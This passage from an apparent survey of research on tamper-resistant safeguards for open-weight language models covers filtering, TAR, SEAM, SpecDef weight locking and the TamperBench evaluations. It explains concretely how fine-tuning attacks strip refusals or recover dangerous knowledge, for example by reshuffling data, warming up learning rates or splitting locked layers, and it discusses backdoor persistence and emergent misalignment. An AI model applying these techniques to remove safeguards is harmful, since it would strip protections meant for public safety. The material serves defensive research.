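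Fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of filtering without using any of the excluded data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved too. Their average correlation with measured results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, although an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that some relevant information may already be present in a filtered model's internal activations.

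### Knowledge and willingness

Adding safety examples to pretraining, like inserting a backdoor, implants a behaviour that has to survive later training. Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning knowledge that tampering would otherwise recover, so it doesn't depend on persistence in the same sense.

The evidence of resistance to tampering is much stronger for filtering than for safety examples in pretraining. Researchers have fine-tuned filtered models on the material that was removed and measured how much training it took for the models to learn it. The studies of safety examples in pretraining mostly tested whether the behaviour survived ordinary post-training or fine-tuning on mathematics problems or chemistry texts, so they are evidence about accidental erosion, not tampering.

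O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining* by fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. One model had been trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. They did not test the full method, which also includes refusals and moral education and could do better.

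They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or willing to help with a harmful request. This would explain why filtering protected against dangerous biology while training on only the safest text left Maini and colleagues' model easier to attack. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model needs little more than ordinary language skills to write a threatening message, and removing those skills would make it useless. To prevent this kind of harm, the developer still has to teach the model to refuse and find a way to make the refusals last.

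## Does practising against fine-tuning attacks make a safeguard last?

Practice helps against attacks that closely resemble the practised ones, but outside testers who varied the attacks found that little of the protection was left. To practise, a developer simulates later training while building the safeguard, measures how much of the safeguard remains afterwards, and adjusts the original weights so that more of it remains. Ordinary safety training lowers the behaviour loss L(θ) at the current weights. Practice lowers it at the weights an attacker would end up with:

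min_θ average of L(attack(θ))

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. SAM also prepares a model for weight changes, but only for one short step in the direction that increases the loss. Sequential Backdoor Learning is closer to simulating an attack, since it fine-tunes a backdoored classifier the way a later user might. For language models, developers have simulated dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

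A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the benefit and two drawbacks of practising against attacks. Suppose the behaviour loss is ½ × 100 × w² and an attack always raises w by 0.1. A model released at w = 0 has a loss of 0 before the attack and 0.5 after it. If the developer trains only on the loss after the attack, w moves to −0.1, and the attack then brings it back to 0, where the loss is 0. However, the loss before the attack is 0.5, so the behaviour is weaker until someone attacks the model. The protection also depends on the attack's length. A longer attack that raises w by 0.2 leaves a loss of 0.5, compared with 2 for the model released at w = 0, so training reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

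### How Tampering Attack Resistance works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known method of this kind, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it mainly to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from giving out dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and also tried it on refusals of harmful requests.

They begin with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, they assign a fixed random direction to each token and train the model's activations on dangerous text to point that way. At the same time, they train the model to predict harmless text as usual. Then come 750 rounds of practice, each with four steps:

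1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. For biology, the group draws the attack from six set-ups, which combine two learning rates with three kinds of data. One kind starts with harmless text and switches to dangerous text partway through.
2. At several points during this attack, measure a tamper-resistance loss on dangerous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
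3. Return to the original weights and measure a retain loss on harmless text.
4. Update the original weights to lower both losses.

The full objective is

λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the two λs set how much each loss counts.

The obvious tamper-resistance loss would be the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, so that practice makes the attack go badly. An earlier method did this. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps and then quickly came down again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions:

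entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each one. Entropy reaches its maximum, log 128,256 ≈ 11.8, when the model gives every token the same probability. L_TR is negative entropy, so minimizing it during practice pushes the attacked model towards random guessing on dangerous text. By the end of practice, entropy was high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, the group instead used the direct preference optimization loss, which is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

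The retain loss protects the model's usefulness. It is the usual prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations before practice.

The tamper-resistance loss is hard to differentiate because it depends on θ through 64 steps of training. If Δ(θ) is the total change the attack makes, the attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), and the exact gradient is

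(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ′)

I is the identity matrix, and ∂Δ/∂θ describes how the attack's path would change if it started from slightly different weights. Calculating this term for a model with 8 billion weights would take far too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues leave it out. They calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones, much as SAM does after its uphill step. The shortcut is exact in the one-weight example, where the attack always makes the same move. In a real model, it leaves out how changing the starting weights could make the attack's path less effective.

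The researchers also save time by treating the intermediate points of one simulated attack as shorter attacks. Even so, the method takes 750 rounds of 64 steps, or 48,000 simulated steps, and they note that larger models would need a more efficient procedure.

### What the developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each biology model with 26 versions of fine-tuning and each other model with 24, usually for 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

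| Topic | Defence | General knowledge before attack | Dangerous topic before attack | Dangerous topic after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
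| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On average, TAR lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others. A smaller λ_TR reduced this loss but also weakened the protection. Lowering it from 4 to 1 for biology raised general knowledge to 62.5%, but also raised average accuracy on the dangerous topic after the attacks to 39.9%.

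The attacks varied widely in how well they worked. In biology, 18 of the 26 left accuracy at 30% or below. But attacks with a much lower learning rate than those simulated in training raised it to about 60%, and one that used LoRA raised it to 68%, almost as high as in the undefended model. The simulated attacks had always trained all the weights, at one of two learning rates. A tamperer needs only one attack that works, so the 68% is more informative than the average of 35.2%.

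Practising against a particular attack helps a safeguard resist it. An early version of TAR was weak against attacks that combined dangerous and harmless text. Adding a similar attack to the practice reduced accuracy after those attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. Longer practice attacks also made the protection last longer. A developer can therefore repair weaknesses one at a time, but only after someone has found them.

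For refusals, the gain from TAR was small. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time on average with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before any fine-tuning, they worked 31.4% of the time with TAR and 14.7% without it. TAR also reduced the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

From the one-weight example, we would expect a model to become less safe before an attack so that it can be safer afterwards. This effect is even clearer in the biology experiments. When the group skipped the initial safeguard and only practised against attacks, the model's accuracy on the dangerous topic was 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after them.

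TAR allowed some harmless fine-tuning. Training on economics texts raised the biology model's accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. When TAR resisted an attack, however, the model usually lost much of its general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that it could affect an honest user whose data happen to include some restricted material.

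### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use that damage as a defence. Their method, SEAM, prepares a model so that learning from harmful examples also ruins its general ability. An attacker who fine-tuned the model to stop refusing would then be left with a useless one.

SEAM uses two gradients. One, g_a, comes from the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to lower. The other, g_b, comes from the loss on ordinary answers, which is low when the model is useful. The self-destructive loss is their cosine similarity:

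L_sd = g_a·g_b / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

Lowering the similarity between the attacker's gradient, g_a, and the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_b, turns them towards opposite directions. Once the similarity is negative, an attacker's step of −ηg_a raises the ordinary loss by about −η g_a·g_b. For example, if both gradients have length 2 and their similarity is −0.5, then g_a·g_b is −2, and a step with η = 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.02. P-Trojan used the same product for the opposite purpose, to make ordinary training reinforce a backdoor.

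A few steps might not do enough damage to deter anyone. SEAM therefore adds an unlearning loss, which pushes the model away from harmful answers before release, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. A third loss trains the model to give refusals written by GPT-4o. The complete objective is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

where L_ul is the unlearning loss and L_up the loss on the refusals. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. Without L_sd, attacks barely affected its general ability, so that term is responsible for the self-destruction.

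To lower L_sd, the developer has to know how both gradients change as the weights move, and that depends on the curvature matrices of the two losses. These are too large to calculate, but SEAM needs only their products with certain directions. For a direction v, the product is approximately

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

So the developer shifts the weights slightly along v, recalculates the gradient, and compares it with the original. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.001. Much smaller and much larger values both made the estimate unreliable.

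They trained a Llama-2-7B model this way for 500 steps. In one test, they built the defence with harmful examples from seven categories, then attacked it with examples from the others. An automatic classifier scored how harmful the responses were, and they measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defence | General ability, SEAM |
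|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

The strong attacks destroyed the model, as intended. The weakest attack was the most successful, because it changed the weights too little to damage the model much. Elsewhere in their experiments, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general ability is above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack barely succeeded, although the undefended model was more than twice as harmful.

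SEAM reduced general ability far less than TAR did, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original model (16% against 24%). When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, harmfulness was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, and general ability stayed at about 51%. The ordinary examples presumably repaired the damage as it occurred. This helps a customer whose data contain some harmful examples by accident, but it also suggests that a tamperer might add ordinary examples to keep the model intact. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that also rewarded the model for keeping its ordinary abilities, and report that SEAM withstood it. They leave to future work other attacks designed to learn harmful behaviour without triggering the damage.

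### How small changes overturned early claims

TAR's developers tested its first public version, from 2024, against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton and Google examined the published models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that minor changes to the tests could reverse the results. The group also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise.

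The simplest change was to repeat an attack with the training examples in a different order. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their software always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks on the TAR biology model. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy. In the new tests, each attack exceeded 60% accuracy in the best of its five runs.

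Attacks also succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. The first TAR model seemed to have almost no knowledge of dangerous biology when the testers asked questions in the standard format and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. But when they used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right without any fine-tuning.

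To find out why TAR worked at all, the group looked at the start of each attack. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these steps moved the weights so far that the model stopped working. An attacker can avoid this by starting more gently, and the attacks that did so recovered most of the knowledge far more reliably. TAR's developers interpret similar curves differently. In their runs, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, which they take as evidence that the practice worked as intended. Both explanations may be partly right, since practice could have surrounded the released weights with a region where the model's predictions are useless, and a careful attacker can go around it.

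Fine-tuning TAR on harmless biology text also recovered much of the dangerous knowledge, so TAR had suppressed that knowledge without erasing it.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that they had found dangerous material in the supposedly harmless data used for the retain loss. After they removed it and trained new models, changing the question format no longer revealed the hidden knowledge. Qi and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that the new model was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

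The developers traced the problem with example order to a software bug that ignored their random settings, so every order they tested had already occurred during practice. After they fixed it, the protection held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, but results varied at 1,000 steps. In the final paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", and the results in the table above come from this corrected version. Its attacks include a short warm-up of the learning rate, but not the longer warm-up and gradual decrease that Qi and colleagues found so effective.

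### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defences in detail. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test for many defences in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

Two of the nine attacks fine-tune on harmless text, to imitate accidental erosion of the safeguard. Six fine-tune on harmful examples, in some cases translated into French or combined with jailbreak prompts. The last changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

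A real attacker would try different settings, so the group ran 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, or 6,720 trials in total. An automated search chose the learning rate, the number of steps (at most 1,024) and other settings, using earlier results to guide later choices. A ninth attack needed too much compute to search this way.

After each trial, the group measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1. A response must be compliant, specific and convincing to score high. They also tested general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They discarded every trial that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the search could select a broken model. In one case, the selected version of Qwen3-8B had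 fallen from 59% to 18% accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One jailbreak method was the most effective attack on 14 models and averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. In a smaller test, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 0.86 and 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

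Some of the smallest models seemed more resistant, but mainly because they were less capable. After harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on average and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Of the five defended models, TAR's did best. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, and after harmful tampering it refused 38% of requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. But before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from the model often failing to answer in the required format. When another model graded the content of its answers, its score rose to 24%. The limit on lost ability was also easy to meet, because an attacked TAR model needed to score only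 about 16%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

### Defences rebuilt by the testers

A published model shows only how a defence worked in one training run, with one set of training choices. Hossain and colleagues therefore also trained seven defences themselves on three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B). They used the settings each defence's developers recommended, then repeated the full search for attacks. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.85 under the harmful attacks.

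| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Simulates one harmful training step and limits how much it helps the attacker | Within 0.04 of no defence* |
| CRL | Groups the activations for harmful prompts together | Within 0.04 of no defence* |
| RSN-Tune | Strengthens neurons that respond to harmful requests | Within 0.04 of no defence* |
| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers, so that harmful training damages general ability | Within 0.04 of no defence* |
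| TAR | Practises against longer simulated attacks | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | At least 0.70, with MMLU-Pro at 7–9% on the Llama models |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs activations during safety training | At least 0.70, with MMLU-Pro at 7–9% on the Llama models |

*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

SDD is the closest of these to SEAM, which the group did not test. SDD failed under a search that discards damaged models, so self-destruction probably deters an attacker only if it happens under nearly all training settings. Otherwise, an attacker who can run 40 trials will keep a model that was not damaged.

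Faulty reimplementations of the defences could also explain such poor results, so the group checked most of them in easier conditions. Booster reduced harmfulness after one attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, and the group roughly reproduced the SDD developers' findings. These defences seem to work against the attacks they were designed for. RSN-Tune, however, showed no benefit even with its developers' own code. Training on the same datasets without CTRL's rewriting method also damaged general ability, so the damage seen with CTRL may come from a poor choice of data or settings.

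The recommended settings might not suit newer models, so Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified TAR that simulates only one step. They tuned them against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. Under that attack, tuning Booster lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tuning the simplified TAR lowered it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. In most cases, the tuned versions also reduced general ability less than the standard ones did.

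Harmfulness was at least 0.82 under the full-strength LoRA attack with every version of both defences. Tuning the defences could therefore make them useful against accidental weakening of safety training, but not against deliberate tampering.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds?

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Casper and colleagues noticed this pattern, and Hossain and colleagues use it to motivate their benchmark.

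Much of the gap comes from who chooses the attack. Developers usually test a fixed list of attacks, which tend to resemble the ones they practised against. In TAR's original biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same dataset with different settings, and the main result was an average over all 28. Outside testers search for settings that make an attack succeed and report the worst case. No trial in TamperBench ran for more than 1,024 steps, so a defence that could withstand several thousand steps should have passed easily.

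Random variation between runs widens the gap further. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, depending on the order of the examples. A developer who runs it once will probably see it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of at least one success, and can discard the failed runs.

The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is therefore a poor measure of tamper resistance unless the claim also specifies the attacks and the number of attempts. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to ratings for household safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim about a language model could be just as limited and still be useful.

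The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are a different case because they never learned the dangerous material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in their developers' tests, but TamperBench covers only refusal-based safeguards, so it provides no evidence for or against that figure. For safeguards that leave the knowledge in the weights, even a reliable step count would be an incomplete measure of robustness, because Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM can also fail without any fine-tuning.

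## Why is a safeguard harder to preserve than a backdoor?

A safeguard is harder to preserve than a backdoor mainly because the people who want to remove it know which inputs to train on. A backdoor's trigger almost never appears in later training data, and someone who wants to clean the model usually doesn't know what the trigger is. Refusals cover every kind of harmful request, and a tamperer can write some of these requests, pair them with compliant answers and fine-tune the model on them.

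### What the remover knows

Gradient compatibility is negative if a step of later training weakens a behaviour. It depends on whether the training data include the inputs that the behaviour covers.

| Behaviour | Later training | Does the data include those inputs? | Expected compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Ordinary task | No | Near zero |
| Backdoor | Trigger inputs with normal answers | Yes | Strongly negative |
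| Refusals | Ordinary task | Rarely | Near zero |
| Refusals | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Yes | Strongly negative |

Backdoors last longer than safeguards largely because few people know the trigger. Someone who did know it could attack a backdoor as directly as a tamperer attacks refusals.

To see how direct the conflict is, suppose a model has only two possible answers to a harmful request. It refuses with probability q and complies with probability 1 − q. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of refusing, log[q/(1 − q)]. The two losses then have these gradients:

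refusal loss, −log q: −(1 − q) ∇z

tamperer's loss, −log(1 − q): q ∇z

The gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and if q is 0.99, the tamperer's is 99 times as long. Training the model to refuse more reliably means the tamperer has to change it more, but it doesn't weaken the gradient from the first harmful examples. The conflict is less extreme in real models because they have many possible answers, but Yi and colleagues' measurements show that purely harmful data still push against refusals on average.

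*RefusalGuard* reports that as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the model's original refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. The training changed the refusal mechanism as well as reducing its use.

For backdoors, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied the case of near-zero compatibility. They trained an image classifier for ten passes on data that contained a backdoor, then for 100 passes on clean data alone. The backdoor still worked every time. They also proved a condition under which this must happen. If the model's output f is roughly linear in its weights, then for a trigger input x,

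f(x, θ_clean) ≈ f(x, θ_backdoor) + ∇f · (θ_clean − θ_backdoor)

where θ_backdoor and θ_clean are the weights before and after the clean training. If that training moves the weights at right angles to ∇f, the last term is zero and the output on trigger inputs does not change.

In the experiment, the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients was 71° after the first stage and 73° after the second. The group treats about 70° as close enough to a right angle, although it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.34. The condition doesn't hold for every backdoor, because clean fine-tuning removed ordinary backdoors from Pham and colleagues' classifiers.

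### Narrow and broad behaviours

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even though its gradient starts almost at right angles to the refusal gradient. Guo and colleagues found attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and examples chosen for low conflict did about as much damage as the others. The remover's knowledge is therefore not the whole explanation, and near-zero compatibility at the start is not enough to protect refusals.

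Some of their other measurements suggest a reason. They checked which words each layer's activations favoured at the start of an answer to a harmful request. After harmless fine-tuning, refusal words still grew stronger through the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. A fixed refusal-style prefix cut attack success by 50% without any change to the weights.

Everyday instruction data may therefore be more related to refusals than it looks. Nearly every example trains the model to answer a request, and no trigger separates refusals from that general habit. Backdoors also fade quickly when they appear on ordinary inputs, as one of Zhan and colleagues' did, or when training changes how a model answers every prompt, as pirate training does.

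In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions as well. This behaviour is broad but harmful, so it can be used to test whether breadth alone makes a behaviour easy to remove. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. If that result is typical, broad behaviours are easy to train away whether they are good or bad.

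The evidence is contested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. Superficial features of the new data may likewise explain some of the suppression in other experiments.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies often eliminate bad behaviour on standard tests, but some of it remains when a prompt resembles the original bad examples. Several training set-ups produced models with no measured misalignment unless the prompt contained such a cue. The experiments were small and artificial, but they fit the idea that behaviour tied to specific kinds of prompt outlasts behaviour that appears across many kinds.

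### Steps and distance

A developer might try to offset these disadvantages by making the safeguard hold over a large region of weight space. Suppose it works as long as the weights stay within a distance r of their released values, and each training step moves them by at most s. Removing it then takes at least r/s steps. The developer can try to increase r, but the tamperer can increase s by raising the learning rate. If r is 10, raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the minimum from 1,000 steps to 100.

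Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by fine-tuning protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until the models answered more than 60% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly. The table gives the average number of steps this took for some of the defences, with the learning rate at the top of each column.

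| Defence | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO with SAM | Not within 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The results for TAR follow the simple formula closely at the second and third learning rates, where steps multiplied by learning rate come to 0.00063 and 0.00066. At the lowest rate, reaching the same product would take about 650 steps, so a test that stopped at 510 would have ended shortly before the attack succeeded. A developer who tried only that rate could have reported that TAR withstood the attack. At the highest rate, larger steps no longer helped the attack.

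Rosati and colleagues also attacked a model from *Deep Ignorance* whose pretraining data had been strictly filtered. It reached the target after about 126 steps at the highest rate, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. The two results are hard to compare because even the unfiltered model scored only about 44% on multiple-choice questions in those tests, so an attack that reaches 60% seems to have taught the model more than the filter had removed.

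### Locking the weights

Tamperers can't make their training steps arbitrarily large. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature L, a step with learning rate η changes a weight's distance w from the minimum to (1 − ηL)w. If η is greater than 2/L, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows, and training diverges. A developer who raises the curvature of the tamperer's loss therefore forces the tamperer to use a lower learning rate.

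Rosati and colleagues considered this approach alongside two others. Releasing a model at a poor local minimum, from which training can't escape, doesn't work well because such points are rare, hard to find and often escapable. Moving the released weights further from those the tamperer wants is also difficult, since pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. For well-behaved (convex) losses, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

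D √(2L/ε)

steps, where D is the distance to the solution. A developer has little control over D, but can make L almost as large as they like. Raising it a million times increases this number of steps a thousand times.

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues) proposes a way to do this without changing the model's answers. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts, called singular values, make up the matrix's spectrum. The method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a large number α, then inserts layers that shrink the same directions by the same factor.

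Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both equal to 1. The locked version has a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, which gives the same output. With a squared-error loss, ½(abx − t)², and an input x of 1, the curvature for b is a². Locking therefore raises the curvature from 1 to 1,000,000 and lowers the highest stable learning rate for b from 2 to 0.000002. At that learning rate, other weights, which need steps of ordinary size, hardly move. In a real model, the updates can become too small to have any numerical effect.

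Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of a Llama model that had already gone through unlearning. With a multiplier of α = 10,000, every attack diverged at every learning rate in the table above, usually within about ten steps. Even far larger multipliers changed the model's scores on standard tests by at most about one percentage point. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. Three optimizers that adjust to the shape of the loss did not overcome the defense at high multipliers.

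The lock was less reliable for refusals. The only value of α at which every attack with harmful answers diverged was 1,000,000. A weak lock could help the tamperer, because higher curvature also means larger gradients. At the lowest learning rate, the attack took an average of 293 steps without the lock and 33 with α = 1,000, although at least one of the three locked runs badly damaged the model.

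Someone who understands the method can undo it. In the small example, multiplying 1,000 by 0.001 restores the original model, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that a tamperer could merge the real layers in the same way. They did not try to hide the extra layers better, because they found a more general attack that would work even if the layers were well hidden.

The tamperer splits each locked layer into k layers and spreads the stretching evenly among them. If the largest singular value was M, each new layer's is only M^(1/k). A value of 1,000,000 becomes 1,000 with two layers, 100 with three and 10 with six. For a network with n layers, this adds at most (k − 1)n layers. A developer who squares the multiplier only doubles the number of layers the tamperer needs.

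The group first tested this attack on a model with one locked layer. One additional layer was enough to restore training when α was 100,000, two when it was 1,000,000 and three when it was a billion. They then locked every layer of a language model with 360 million weights, whose refusals normally disappeared within ten training steps. Undoing the lock made the model about four times as large when α was 100,000, six times when it was 1,000,000 and ten times when it was 10,000,000. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The added expense is minor for a small model and could be substantial for a very large one, but an organisation that can afford to run large models could probably pay it.

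Rosati and colleagues also proved, under common assumptions about the rest of the network, that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. They conclude that any safeguard that works by slowing training is open to the same attack. Researchers will have to show that newer locks, such as the one Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues propose in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, either avoid this weakness or make the attack very resource-intensive.

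### Is a higher cost worth having?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes tamper-proof computer chips, which withstand every relevant attacker, from tamper-resistant ones, which only some attackers have the resources to break. The same distinction suits language models. Nobody has built a tamper-proof language model, so the practical question is which attackers lack the resources to break a given safeguard.

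When safety training erodes by accident, there is no attacker to stop. A team that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to keep raising the learning rate until the refusals disappear, or to split layers to get around a lock. The comparison with backdoors is much stronger here, because the later training resembles what a backdoor normally has to survive. Rosati and colleagues likewise consider their approach useful where nobody is trying to defeat it, for example to make accidental removal of refusals harder, but rule it out as a guarantee against determined attackers. In their view, even a large training cost deters only people with little skill or money, not a state that is developing weapons.

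Qi and colleagues also see promise in raising an attacker's costs, but warn against relying heavily on current methods. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no current measure offers a hard guarantee for open-weight models, but several together can meaningfully reduce risk.

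Making a safeguard harder to remove helps less when people can share modified models. Only one person has to remove it, because that person can upload the result for everyone else, as people have done with thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face. The added difficulty therefore protects a popular model only if nobody who can overcome it wants to share the result. It may do more for specialized models that few people would bother to unlock.

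The difficulty of fine-tuning also matters only if attackers have no easier method. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* notes that even if a model's weights were impossible to modify, an attacker might train a second model to imitate it and then modify that one.

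A lock on a model could have legal value even if it is easy to break. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues compare their lock to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, which is protected by laws against circumvention. If such laws covered model locks, a site that hosts models would have clearer grounds to remove an unlocked copy. People who unlock a model privately would probably be as hard to stop as people who copy films.

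### Correcting a safeguard's mistakes

A safeguard that resists training also resists correction. SpecDef blocks training on all data, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation. A user could not teach accounting to a model protected by SpecDef or repair it with safety examples, although a few such examples normally restore lost refusals.

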